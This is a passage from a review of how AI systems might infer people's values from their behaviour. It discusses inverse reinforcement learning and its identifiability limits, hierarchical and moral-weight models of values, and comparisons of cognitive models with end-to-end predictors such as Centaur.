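Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a delivery is worth 1 to the woman. Now add a reward of 990 for entering the shop and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If she multiplies the worth of anything one step away by 0.99, the penalty feels like 990 as she enters, so the two cancel and she behaves exactly as before. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.99 therefore can't rule out the added reward and penalty. But if her real factor is 0.98, the penalty feels like only 980, so each visit to the shop would be worth 10, ten times as much as a delivery. An assistant that combined the added reward and penalty with her real factor would keep sending her in and out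 of the shop.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about the effects of actions, such as misjudging how likely the shop is to have milk. They also show that tiny errors in the record of behaviour can be enough to get someone's values wrong. Someone who slightly prefers cooking to a takeaway might cook on 50.2% of evenings, and someone who slightly prefers the takeaway might cook on 49.8%, so two people with opposite preferences can behave almost identically. Confusing the two will usually do little damage, because neither minds much either way. It would matter more if the person cared a great deal but chose almost at random for some other reason, such as tiredness.

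These are all worst-case results. Few designers would accept a reward function that gives a woman 990 for walking into a shop, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such functions in advance might avoid some of the problems. They add that this isn't straightforward, because the true reward function has to remain among those allowed. In the simulations of common biases mentioned earlier, a roughly right model of the bias removed much of the error. So small mistakes don't always ruin the inference, but with the standard models there is no guarantee that they won't.

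Designers could try to reduce the errors by learning how people plan from data instead of specifying it themselves. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the rewards in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties. Learning both at once from the same behaviour raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning about people's mistakes make another common simplification by assuming that people's way of acting stays fixed. Someone who has just moved to a new town doesn't yet know which shop is cheapest, so her early choices are a poor guide to what she likes.

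### Which level counts as the person

Even if a model got all of this right, a hierarchy of values, goals and plans would not determine which level's goals count as the person's own. Suppose the woman stops at a café on the way to her neighbour's house and the ice cream melts. If she stopped because she thought the café sold milk, she made a mistake in carrying out the errand. If she stopped because she likes the café, that part of her plan had its own goal, which conflicted with the goal of the errand.

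A good enough model of her plans might distinguish these two cases, but it still couldn't determine whether going to the café was a lapse or part of what she values. She might wish she could stop going, or she might think a life of nothing but errands would be miserable. If she has no settled view, there may be several equally good answers.

*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* uses a popular division of the mind into a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2. In its example, someone on a diet chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. For system 1, the doughnut is worth 1 and the smoothie 0, while for system 2, the doughnut is worth −1 and the smoothie 1. System 2 makes the decision, but overriding system 1 takes effort, which carries a penalty of $\psi$.

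Choosing the smoothie is therefore worth $1 - \psi$ and choosing the doughnut is worth −1. If $\psi$ is 3, she eats the doughnut. But if she chooses today what to eat tomorrow, system 1 has less influence because it discounts the future more steeply. With the discount factors from the paper's simulation (0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2), the smoothie is worth 0.99 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.81 and the doughnut is worth −0.99, so she orders the smoothie.

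Inverse reinforcement learning that treats a person as a single rational chooser can misread her goals and recommend changes that make her worse off. The paper adapts the method to infer the rewards of both the impulsive system 1 and the deliberative system 2, but it can identify which changes help her only by assuming that system 2's rewards are her true ones. That assumption is plausible for dieting, but less so elsewhere. For example, she might help her neighbour on impulse and regret the lost evening whenever she thinks about it. If system 2's rewards always count as her true ones, an assistant should help her resist the impulse to be kind.

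### Which assumptions can be checked

A cognitive model has the advantage that its designers must write down many of their assumptions, so other people can question them. Anyone who reads the list of two goals can ask whether the woman might be earning money, then look for payments or ask her. They can also ask what she believed about the shop's opening hours. Researchers can estimate how she discounts the future by offering her choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, although Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of people's discount rates vary a good deal.

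Some assumptions cannot be checked by observation alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who repeatedly choose among a few options and learn from the results. The observer sees their choices but not the results. Suppose a café is good on 40% of visits, but the customer perceives half of the bad visits as good. She will behave exactly like an unbiased customer whose café is good on 70% of visits (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). However long the observer watches, the observer can only guess which of the two customers this is.

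Biechy and colleagues show that an experiment can sometimes identify a bias when observation alone cannot. The more a customer with confirmation bias expects to enjoy the café, the more she discounts a bad visit. If the observer arranges a long run of bad visits, an unbiased customer will stop going, while a biased one who was already confident she would enjoy the café will keep going. The proof applies to idealised learners, and the same test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on what the person expects. The test also requires someone to spoil the customer's visits on purpose, which conflicts with the aim of serving her.

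No experiment could settle whether the visit to the café or the errand better represents what the woman cares about. The designers have to decide, preferably after asking her. In a cognitive model, other people can at least find that decision and object to it. An end-to-end predictor that gives her a score for caring relies on similar assumptions, for example that a delivery means the same in her life as in the lives of the people in its training data. But it has no list of goals in which someone could notice that paid work is missing.

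## How can a system learn about values a person has never acted on?

An observer who interpreted all of a person's actions correctly would still learn only part of what she cares about, because many situations never come up. The woman who takes groceries to her neighbour has never had to decide what to do about his cat while he is in hospital. De Font-Reaulx points out that he would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had the chance to show this by running away from one.

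He states this value generalisation problem formally. Let $V$ be a function that gives how much each outcome a person cares about is worth to her, including outcomes she has never thought of. Her behaviour can reveal $V$ for only some of these outcomes. Two systems could match $V$ on those outcomes and still disagree about all the rest. The problem grows as systems become more capable. A music player only has to predict someone's taste in songs, whereas a much more capable system would need to predict her attitude to outcomes that nobody has faced.

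### Values held because of other values

People care about things that seem to have little in common, such as burgers, free speech and the survival of the tiger. This makes their attitude to something new harder to predict than if they valued everything in proportion to how pleasant it was. Many researchers conclude from this variety that human values are irreducibly complex. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is a mistake, because people want many things for the sake of other things.

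His argument extends a familiar way of explaining actions. Miriam gets a flu shot because she wants to be vaccinated. She wants to be vaccinated because she wants to avoid flu and believes that the vaccine helps. Someone who knew only that she wants to avoid flu, and what she believes about vaccines, could therefore work out that she would want one. The inference also runs the other way, from the shot to wanting the vaccination, and from there to wanting to avoid flu. (De Font-Reaulx uses "value" for anything a person cares about, so being vaccinated counts as a value for him, although it is closer to a goal in the sense used so far.)

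In his formula, the worth of an outcome $o$ has two parts:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is how much the person values the outcome $o$ for its own sake. The impact is how much better or worse she expects another outcome $x_i$ to turn out if $o$ happens than if it doesn't.

Suppose the neighbour's distress is worth −10 to the woman. She thinks he is 60% likely to be distressed if nobody feeds his cat and 10% likely if she feeds it. If she has no feelings about the cat itself, feeding it is worth (−10 × 0.1) − (−10 × 0.6), or 5. Then she hears that his daughter has taken the cat home. Feeding the cat is now worth 0 because it would no longer affect his distress, but she cares about him as much as before. An assistant that had recorded only that feeding the cat is worth 5 would keep ordering cat food, while one that had represented her concern for the neighbour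 could turn to arranging visits.

De Font-Reaulx attributes the second kind of error to utility functions, which, like preference orderings, leave out a person's reasons. For example, a system using inverse reinforcement learning might infer from Miriam's flu shot that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. Observing what people do after their beliefs change can help correct this error. If the woman keeps visiting the cat at the daughter's house, she was probably fond of it all along.

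His evidence for the structure is that people easily predict one another's values. He is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health. But this example doesn't distinguish his theory from a simpler one, because a system could predict the cousin's answer from a survey alone, which would show that hardly anyone wants a scorpion in the bedroom.

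De Font-Reaulx accepts that statistical prediction sometimes works, as when Spotify recommends a band that the listener has never heard. He objects that many situations are too personal to have close precedents in the population, and that some outcomes have no precedent at all. The first objection is more convincing, because few people's records will contain this combination of a neighbour, a cat and a daughter, yet the reasoning about them is simple. The second seems too strong, since a new epidemic would resemble earlier ones in ways that a statistical model could use.

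To reason this way, an observer must first learn the woman's basic values and beliefs, but everyday acts are only weakly linked to values. If the observer wrongly concludes that she cares about the neighbour, every value derived from that conclusion will be wrong too. De Font-Reaulx offers an argument rather than an experiment, so how often this would happen is unknown.

### Learning whose welfare counts

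Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, worked out a mathematical model for one important kind of value, which is how much weight people give to the welfare of others. They wanted to explain how children can learn this from a limited number of examples and then judge cases involving people they have never met. In the model, person $i$ acts on a mixture of her own welfare, $R_i$, and other people's:

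$$U_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,R_i + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij} R_j$$

The number $\gamma_i$ sets how much she cares about others rather than herself, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight she gives to person $j$. Learning a separate weight for every person in her life would take far too many observations, so the model builds each weight from general principles:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_p w_i^p\, f^p(i,j)$$

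Each $f^p$ is 1 if the two people have a certain relationship and 0 if they don't. The five relationships are family, membership of the same group, exchange of favours, membership of a wider circle of cooperative people, and simply both being people. The weights $w_i^p$ describe how much each relationship matters to her, and $\phi_{ij}$ describes any special attachment she has to this particular person.

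Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.5, so she helps when the other person's benefit, multiplied by his weight, exceeds her own cost. She drives her brother to the airport, which costs her 3 and benefits him by 10. This suggests that his weight is above 0.3. She refuses him another favour that would cost her 8 and also benefit him by 10, which suggests that his weight is below 0.8. Neither limit is firm, because the model assumes noisy rationality. Now her sister needs a lift. Giving it would cost her 2 and benefit her sister by 10. The observer has never seen her make a choice that affected her sister, but the sister is also family, and any weight above 0.2 is enough, so the model predicts that she will help.

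That prediction depends on her having helped her brother because he is family. If she helped him because she is fond of him, $\phi$ explains the lift, and she may not give her sister one. The grocery errand is ambiguous in the same way, since she might care about this neighbour without caring much about neighbours in general.

Observations of other people help a system estimate values that a person has never acted on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that each person's weights vary around an average for her group. The observer infers this average together with the individual weights, so each group gets its own population-level prior. They tested this on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. The observer soon had good estimates for its own relatives and group, whom it saw most often, but remained very uncertain about the other group. It saw between 500 and 2,000 decisions, an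 average of 25 to 100 per agent. The agents chose exactly as the model assumes, so the simulation doesn't test whether people do.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar model to real people's answers on the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should save. The weights were on features such as being young, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. The model learned from eight judgements by each person and predicted five more. Its accuracy improved as the researchers added people to the sample, up to 128. A version that treated each person separately was less accurate and did not improve as people were added.

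This model also learns which weights are correlated. Kim and colleagues expect that a culture that highly values infants will also highly value pregnant women. If the correlation within a group were 0.8, someone whose concern for infants was one standard deviation above average would probably be about 0.8 standard deviations above average in her concern for pregnant women, even if she had never judged a case involving one. This also infers one value from another, but it doesn't use her reasons for holding those values, so it can't be used to predict how a value would change if she changed her mind about something.

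The test gives some evidence that the model can handle new combinations of familiar features. It doesn't show that the model can handle unfamiliar kinds of situations, because the five dilemmas were of the same type as the eight, and all thirteen were hypothetical.

Designers also have to choose which principles to build in. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues warn that a machine with too few will learn slowly and generalise badly, while one with too many constraints may be unable to represent the variety of people's moral views. Short lists do seem to leave out relevant considerations. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) compared a hand-built model of Moral Machine choices with a neural network, and found that adding features missing from the hand-built model closed much of the gap between the two. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) likewise reports that extra parameters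 in models of social preferences were worth the added complexity.

### Recording the reasons

A system could also ask people for their reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and represent how values support one another, without fixing which values anyone should hold. The paper compares this to a grammar, which constrains sentences but not what people use them to express.

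They describe several ways to add such structure. A model might accept only considerations that people treat as part of living well, which would exclude wealth sought only as a means to something else. It might require a value to come from experience of real moral situations, or to remain useful across many contexts, as honesty does. It might also require a new value to improve on an old one, for instance by correcting an oversight. The aim is to separate values from cravings, fads and social pressure, which can affect choices in the same way.

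Edelman and colleagues argue that recording the reasons would also help a system in new situations. If someone wants to be healthy for the sake of vitality and joy, an assistant should probably not recommend a miserable regime that adds a few months to her life. They doubt that a written list of values is enough. A system told only to be helpful could respond to a student's take-home exam by supplying the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts, and the instruction doesn't specify which.

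Their main example is a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviewed Americans about questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people began with a biblical prohibition but, on reflection, cared about whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser to follow in a given situation. Afterwards, 89% agreed that both the process and the result were fair. That is high for such a divisive subject, but people can find a result fair even if it wouldn't predict their views on the next question well. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

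### Values that outlast their reasons

In the cat example, a derived value disappeared as soon as the belief behind it changed. In people, such a value may still influence decisions after the belief has changed. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she may end up with a different meal than if she had asked whether she wanted something spicy.

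Aronowitz argues that how people divide up their options is part of what they value, not just a tool for pursuing it. On this account, Masha is ambivalent, and she could become consistent by either changing how she plans or returning to some of her old values.

This makes inference from choices harder. Hamza, another of Aronowitz's characters, cares about birds and is buying windows. He compares single with double glazing and picks double, which is slightly safer for birds. He knows a visible coating would protect them much better, but he doesn't think of windows in those terms while shopping. An observer who assumed he had compared every window would conclude he cares very little about birds. If Hamza often overlooks such distinctions, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent. Someone else might reasonably say he cares about birds and plans badly.

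The evidence for lingering values is indirect. When French and German speakers watch videos of people moving, they divide the action into events at different points, in line with how their languages use verbs. Memories can also be slow to update. These findings suggest that how people divide up the world depends on more than their current values. Aronowitz knows of no study that has looked for traces of past values in how people now divide up their options.

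### Values as learned associations

A rival view is that people mostly get their values by association rather than by deriving them from more basic ones. They pick up concepts such as loyalty and fairness from the language and culture around them, and approval spreads between concepts that often occur together. This would explain why opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to go together, and why so many people hold values that contradict one another. The account is speculative, but if it is right, a language model might fill the gaps in someone's record better than a short list of principles could, because it has learned from much the same material as people have. It could predict that the woman would want the cat fed because, in its training text, people who shop for ill neighbours generally do.

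The two views make similar predictions in most ordinary cases, since a culture's associations include many conclusions that people once reached by reasoning. Their predictions differ when someone has common values and an unusual belief, like a nature lover who thinks that electric cars do more harm than petrol ones. Reasoning alone would lead her to oppose electric cars, but if approval spreads by association, she should also feel somewhat drawn to them, because they so often appear alongside other green causes.

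The experiments by Ponizovskiy and colleagues favour reasons over associations, because changing what a choice seemed to achieve could reverse its link with a value. But participants had only just read the relevant facts, and associations may matter more when nobody has pointed out the consequences. The result is also weaker evidence against using language models than against associations as a theory of how people think, because a language model can take account of an unusual belief if someone mentions it.

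Language models may fail in a different way, by learning the wrong pattern from a person's choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, all of whom happen to have been family doctors. An assistant that had learned what the patient values would recommend a specialist who explains things well, while one that had learned the coincidence would recommend any family doctor.

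To test this, they invented users who chose between AI tools 5, 20 or 40 times. For example, a user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The language model then had to predict the user's choice after the styles were swapped, so that the harmless tool wrote informally and the fair one formally. On a set of 12,000 such questions, nine models picked the option that matched the value only 30% of the time on average, and all nine did worse than chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicit instructions to follow the value helped somewhat, but the scores stayed below 50%.

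It isn't clear that the models were making a mistake when they didn't have those instructions, because the users' earlier choices fitted both explanations equally well. There was also no real person whose next choice could show which was right. A hierarchical model whose variables included values but not writing styles would have scored 100%, because it couldn't have explained the choices by style, but it would have been wrong about anyone who did care about tone. The low scores with the instructions are more worrying. A model can learn a great deal about human values from text and still fail to apply the right one to a particular person, even after being told to look for a value.

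## Which approach predicts the choices of new people better?

In choice experiments, researchers can give a cognitive model and an end-to-end predictor the same data and compare how well they predict choices that neither has seen. So far, end-to-end predictors have usually done as well as cognitive models or better at predicting new people's choices on a familiar task. But a simple theory of choice can do much better than an end-to-end predictor on new questions if the predictor was trained on a narrow range of questions.

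These experiments measure how well models predict choices, such as which slot machine someone plays next, but they don't check what anyone values. The cognitive models are also far simpler than the hierarchical ones described earlier. Each covers a single step, such as how people weigh up a gamble or learn from rewards, rather than the full chain from values through goals and plans to actions.

### Putting a price on gambles

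Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, compared the two approaches on predicting how much a gamble is worth to someone. Participants name the sure amount of money that they would find exactly as good as the gamble, called its certainty equivalent. For someone who is indifferent between \$40 and an even chance of \$100 or nothing, the gamble's certainty equivalent is \$40. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 published papers. One of these papers, a survey of attitudes to risk, supplied 30 of the groups, each from a different country. Each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers.

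The cognitive approach used two economic models. In expected utility theory, people average the value they place on the prizes, weighted by probability, and a single parameter sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal. In cumulative prospect theory, which has four parameters, people can treat gains and losses differently and overweight or underweight some probabilities.

The other two methods were general-purpose predictors, which economists call black boxes. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts gambles by yes-or-no questions about their prizes and probabilities. Kernel regression gives the most weight to people's answers to similar gambles. All four methods take only the prizes and probabilities as input, so for any given gamble, each predicts the same price for everyone in a pool.

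Within a pool, the black boxes won. Andrews and colleagues trained each method on nine tenths of a pool's answers and tested it on the rest. Both black boxes had smaller errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools, but not by much. The error of prospect theory was on average 1.06 times that of the random forest, and the error of expected utility theory was 1.21 times as large. (They divided up answers rather than people, so this is an easier test than predicting a held-out person.)

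They then trained each method on one pool and tested it on another. The error in the second pool is the transfer error. If $f_A$ is the rule learned from pool $A$, and pool $B$ contains $m$ gambles $x_i$ with prices $y_i$, then

$$e_{A \to B} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(f_A(x_i) - y_i\big)^2}$$

The error is roughly how many dollars a typical prediction is off by. With 44 pools, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to choose one for training and another for testing. To forecast the error in a pool nobody has studied yet, Andrews and colleagues report the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all 1,892 errors.

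The next error is guaranteed to fall within this range at least 86% of the time (0.9 × 43/45). This is slightly below the 90% we might expect, because the new pool did not help to set the range. The guarantee holds even if none of the models is right about people, but it assumes that the new pool does not differ systematically from the other 44.

| Method | Transfer error, in dollars | Transfer error relative to fitting the method to the new pool |
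|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The lower ends of the ranges are similar, but the upper ends for the black boxes are about twice as high. So the black boxes often transferred about as well as the economic models but occasionally did very badly. In direct comparisons, the random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the transfers, seldom by much, and in the worst case its error was more than 32 times that of prospect theory. The last column shows how much larger a model's error is when a researcher doesn't collect data in the new pool. For expected utility theory, the error is at most 30% larger in most transfers, while a random forest's error can be over six times as large.

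### New gambles rather than new people

The black boxes don't seem to have done worse mainly because they learned quirks of the people in one pool, such as a fondness for prizes with certain digits. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation on the 30 countries, where participants in all but one pool priced the same 28 gambles. Moving from one country to another therefore changed the people but almost none of the questions. If quirks had been the main problem, the black boxes should still have done worse, but the ranges of transfer error were indistinguishable across methods.

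They then divided the same data by gamble instead of by country. Each method was trained on everyone's answers to one gamble and then predicted their answers to another. This time the economic models predicted much better, by an even wider margin than in the original comparison. The economic models still did better when the training data covered three or five gambles.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate the reason with a small example. Suppose people price an even chance of \$10 or nothing at \$3. Expected utility theory can match this if we assume they are fairly cautious, and a decision tree can match it by always predicting \$3. If people in another country price the same gamble at \$4, both methods are wrong by \$1. Now suppose people price a new gamble, which pays \$20 with 10% probability and \$10 otherwise, at \$11. Expected utility theory predicts just under \$11 because it describes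 how prizes and probabilities combine. The tree still predicts \$3, which is less than the smallest amount the gamble could pay.

The worst failures fit this explanation. In three of the 44 pools, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the training data came from one of these pools, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times for the other pools. A method can't learn how people respond to larger prizes from data in which the prizes never vary, so its designers have to build in an assumption about that response.

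Most of the difference in the original comparison therefore came from the new questions rather than the new populations. When a new population answered familiar questions, the two approaches predicted equally well. This distinction matters for everyday behaviour because the predictor fitted only to the woman's days without a car had much the same limitation as the tree fitted to only one gamble.

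However, this result may not apply to every end-to-end predictor. A random forest starts with no knowledge of money, and here it had on average about 2,750 answers to learn from. When Andrews and colleagues trained the methods on three pools instead of one, the gap between the methods shrank. They also didn't test models that mix economic theory with machine learning. Even a perfect forecast of the prices would show only how cautious people are about money, not why it matters to them, which could be for their own security or their children's education, for example.

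### Centaur

A language model already encodes much about people, as well as basic facts such as that \$20 is more than \$10. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on human choices. The training dataset, Psych-101, contains plain-English transcripts of 160 psychology experiments on topics including gambles, memory and learning from rewards, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Training left Llama's own weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number.

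In their main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and held out the other 10%. They compared it with Llama and with a collection of cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of experiment. Centaur predicted the held-out participants' choices better than the cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments that had a cognitive model to compare.

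Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data, Psych-101. One put a familiar task into a new story. In the original, players choose a spaceship, which usually takes them to the same planet, and then look for treasure there. In the new version, they travel by magic carpet. Another experiment, called Maggie's farm, added a third option to a game in which people learn by trial and error which option gives the highest reward. A third used logic questions from a law school admission test, and Binz and colleagues had excluded all logical reasoning from the training data.

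The table gives the average loss per choice, which is the same measure used to train sequence models. Lower is better.

| Test | What is new besides the people | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out participants | Nothing | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets | The story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | A third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | The kind of task | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

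A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 0.64 for the choices people made, and a loss of 0.56 corresponds to about 0.57. The lower loss is a real improvement, but much of what people did remained unpredictable. Llama came close to the cognitive models without any training on the experiments, which suggests that ordinary text contains a good deal of information about how people choose.

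The biggest gap in the table, on Maggie's farm, is probably the least informative, because the cognitive model barely beat guessing there. Its loss was 0.98, while random guessing among three options gives 1.10. Even Llama without fine-tuning beat it easily. The magic carpets result is more informative because the cognitive model clearly beat the 0.69 that comes from guessing between two options. Centaur still predicted choices better, although it had not been trained on that story.

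The new tasks also differed in how far they were from the training data. Psych-101 included experiments of this kind with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, so Maggie's farm fell between tasks Centaur had been trained on, whereas the random forest had been trained on only one pair of prizes and had to extrapolate well beyond it. The logic questions were further from Centaur's training data, but there was no cognitive model to compare Centaur with, because nobody knows how to build one that would carry over from the other experiments.

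Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted behaviour well in six more experiments from outside its training data, including moral decisions and economic games. Smaller language models and those without the extra training did so less consistently. The moral decisions come closest to values, but Centaur was still tested on predicting which option people picked.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of Centaur, accepts that the model performs remarkably well but argues that anyone evaluating a language model trained in this way must examine the training data carefully. The tests on experiments outside Psych-101 only partly address this concern, because those experiments came from published research, and Llama's training data may have described the tasks and their typical results. But such exposure can't easily explain why Centaur did better than Llama, since both would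 have had the same advantage.

The critique also describes the project as relying on the idea that a model that reproduces human behaviour is in some way aligned with the mechanisms of human thought. This idea is much more doubtful than the predictions themselves, because very different processes can lead to the same choices, as with the optimiser and the anti-optimiser. Centaur may therefore predict a person's choices without representing that person's values.

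### When people follow different rules

The spaceship game shows that one theory may not suit everyone. Suppose a player's spaceship takes her to the planet it visits less often, and she finds treasure there. If she plans ahead, she will switch to the other spaceship next time, because it goes to that planet more often. If she repeats whatever was rewarded, she will choose the same spaceship again. Some people mostly plan, some mostly repeat, and others mix the two.

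Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the game by feeding its own choices back into the model. Its simulated players included planners, repeaters and mixtures of the two, as the human players did, so Centaur had learned how players vary and not just how an average player behaves. In a similar test with a slot-machine game, its average score was 54.1, against 52.8 for people. These simulations show that Centaur can produce a realistic population of players, but they don't show whether it can tell what kind of player a particular person is.

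An end-to-end predictor may be able to adapt to a new person, because it predicts each choice from a transcript that includes the person's earlier ones. This could improve its predictions a great deal. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people choose between two products that several experts have rated. Half of the people go with the majority of experts, half go with the most reliable expert, and everyone follows their own rule 90% of the time. When the two rules disagree, a model with one rule for everyone can do no better than give each product a probability of 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.69. A model that uses each person's own rule has an average log loss of 0.33.

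After someone sides with the reliable expert just once, the probability that this is her rule rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the predicted probability that she will do so again rises to 0.82. The gap between 0.69 and 0.33 is three times Centaur's average lead over the cognitive models. It wouldn't take many choices of this kind to produce a lead as large as Centaur's, even if a cognitive scientist could write down every individual rule.

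A cognitive model can benefit in the same way if its designers include several theories and let the person's choices determine how much weight each one gets:

$$P(\text{choice}) = \sum_k P(\text{theory}_k \mid \text{earlier choices})\, P(\text{choice} \mid \text{theory}_k)$$

Data on other people would set the population-level prior, which is the probability of each theory before any of the new person's choices are known. Comparing Centaur with cognitive models of this kind would show more clearly whether Centaur predicts better because it has no specified mental steps or because it adapts to the individual.

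Centaur may also have the lead because the cognitive models were missing something. Binz and colleagues looked into this with an experiment much like the example, in which people chose between two products rated by four experts of varying reliability. They first had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, describe how people were choosing. According to its description, people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a formal model, this rule explained the choices better than the three strategies in the original research, but not as well as Centaur. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure of fit where lower is better.

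The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations brought the score to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's. The researchers refined and judged the model on the same choices, so it might do a little worse on new people. Still, in this experiment a short, readable model predicted about as well as Centaur once the researchers had found what it was missing.

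The refined model had an estimated probability of 0.83 of being the most common one among the participants. This does not mean that it fits 83% of them. A model can be the most common in a group and still be wrong about most of its members, if those members are spread over several other models.

Centaur's success with held-out participants also doesn't show that it would succeed with a new population. Most participants in Psych-101 come from Western, educated and fairly rich countries, and the held-out participants took part in the same experiments as everyone else. The data include little about participants' ages, personalities or circumstances, so Centaur's predictions about a person must rely almost entirely on her choices in a single experiment.

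### From one version of a task to another

A system that serves someone will often have to predict her choices in one situation from her behaviour in another. Higashi tested a small version of this problem with the system mentioned earlier, which uses an embedding of a person's choices to set the weights of a network. It builds on a recurrent network by Dezfouli and colleagues, which summarised a person from one session of a slot-machine game and reproduced her behaviour in other sessions of the same game.

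In the first experiment, 81 people each played 150 rounds of a two-step decision game and 150 rounds of a three-step version. For each person, Higashi trained the system on the other 80 people's choices in both versions. He then gave it that person's choices in one version and had it predict their choices in the other.

Higashi compared the network with a Q-learning model, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth and revises it after each reward. Higashi fitted this model to the person's choices in the first version and used it to predict their choices in the second. The network predicted people's choices better in both directions, from the first version to the second and from the second to the first. The difference between the two methods accounted for about 14% of the variation in prediction error.

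The comparison favoured the network, which had learned from the other 80 people how players usually behave in the second version, whereas the Q-learning model had only one person's choices in the first. Higashi also trained a network without using individual differences and tested it on held-out people in the same version of the game. It beat a Q-learning model with averaged parameters by about as much (again 14%). The lead in the transfer test might therefore come mostly from a more flexible model and from pooling data, and not from carrying over anything specific to the individual.

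There is better evidence that the embeddings contain information specific to each person. Higashi used one participant's embedding to predict another participant's choices, and the predictions got worse the further apart the two embeddings were. He also had the networks play the game themselves. The networks' rates of picking the high-paying action in the last step correlated with those of the corresponding people at 0.84 to 0.89. For total rewards, the correlation was 0.59 to 0.67. Some of this agreement may be due to the game, because each network faced the same conditions as the corresponding person, and some conditions may have been easier than others.

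To find out what the embeddings represent, Higashi gave the system the choices of 1,000 simulated Q-learners with known parameters. The embeddings varied systematically with how fast a learner revised its estimates and with $\beta$, which measures how consistently it chose the action it rated highest. These are useful facts about how someone makes decisions, but two people could match on both and still want completely different things. In this game, what players wanted was never in doubt because the rules set the rewards.

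A second experiment used data from 60 people who had to recognise blurred digits. The digits were easy or hard to read, and people had to aim for either speed or accuracy, which gives four conditions and twelve possible transfers from one to another. This time, Higashi's system was compared with a network of the same design trained only on the person's own answers in the first condition. Higashi's system did better in all twelve transfers. The result shows the limits of fitting a network to one person's answers, at least when the conditions change. But here too, only Higashi's system had learned from other people what the new condition was like.

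The reviewers raised several of these problems in their reports, which eLife published alongside the paper. Two reviewers thought that the rival models were too weak, and one of them suggested training the same kind of network without the embedding to show what the embedding adds. Another questioned the exclusion of 25 participants, about a fifth of the data. The most basic objection was that two-step and three-step games are variations of one task. One reviewer asked how the method could use someone's performance on a test of attention to predict her memory for faces.

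In reply, Higashi replaced the claim of transfer across tasks with one of transfer across "task conditions". He also added the network trained on a single person, the comparison of embeddings and the simulated play. The reviewers were largely satisfied, though the editors still ask for further comparisons with other models in their assessment. For inferring values, the reviewer's question about attention and faces still matters most, because transfer between two versions of a game is weak evidence that an embedding learned from how a person shops for a neighbour could help predict how that person votes.

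### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from the amount and variety of the training data. In the comparison by Andrews and colleagues, a black box usually learned from a single pool, which might contain only a few different gambles. Centaur was trained on 160 experiments, in addition to everything Llama had learned from text. Higashi's network had far less data, but the data came from people playing the same version of the game he tested it on. A predictor trained on situations close to the new one has less need of a theory to connect them.

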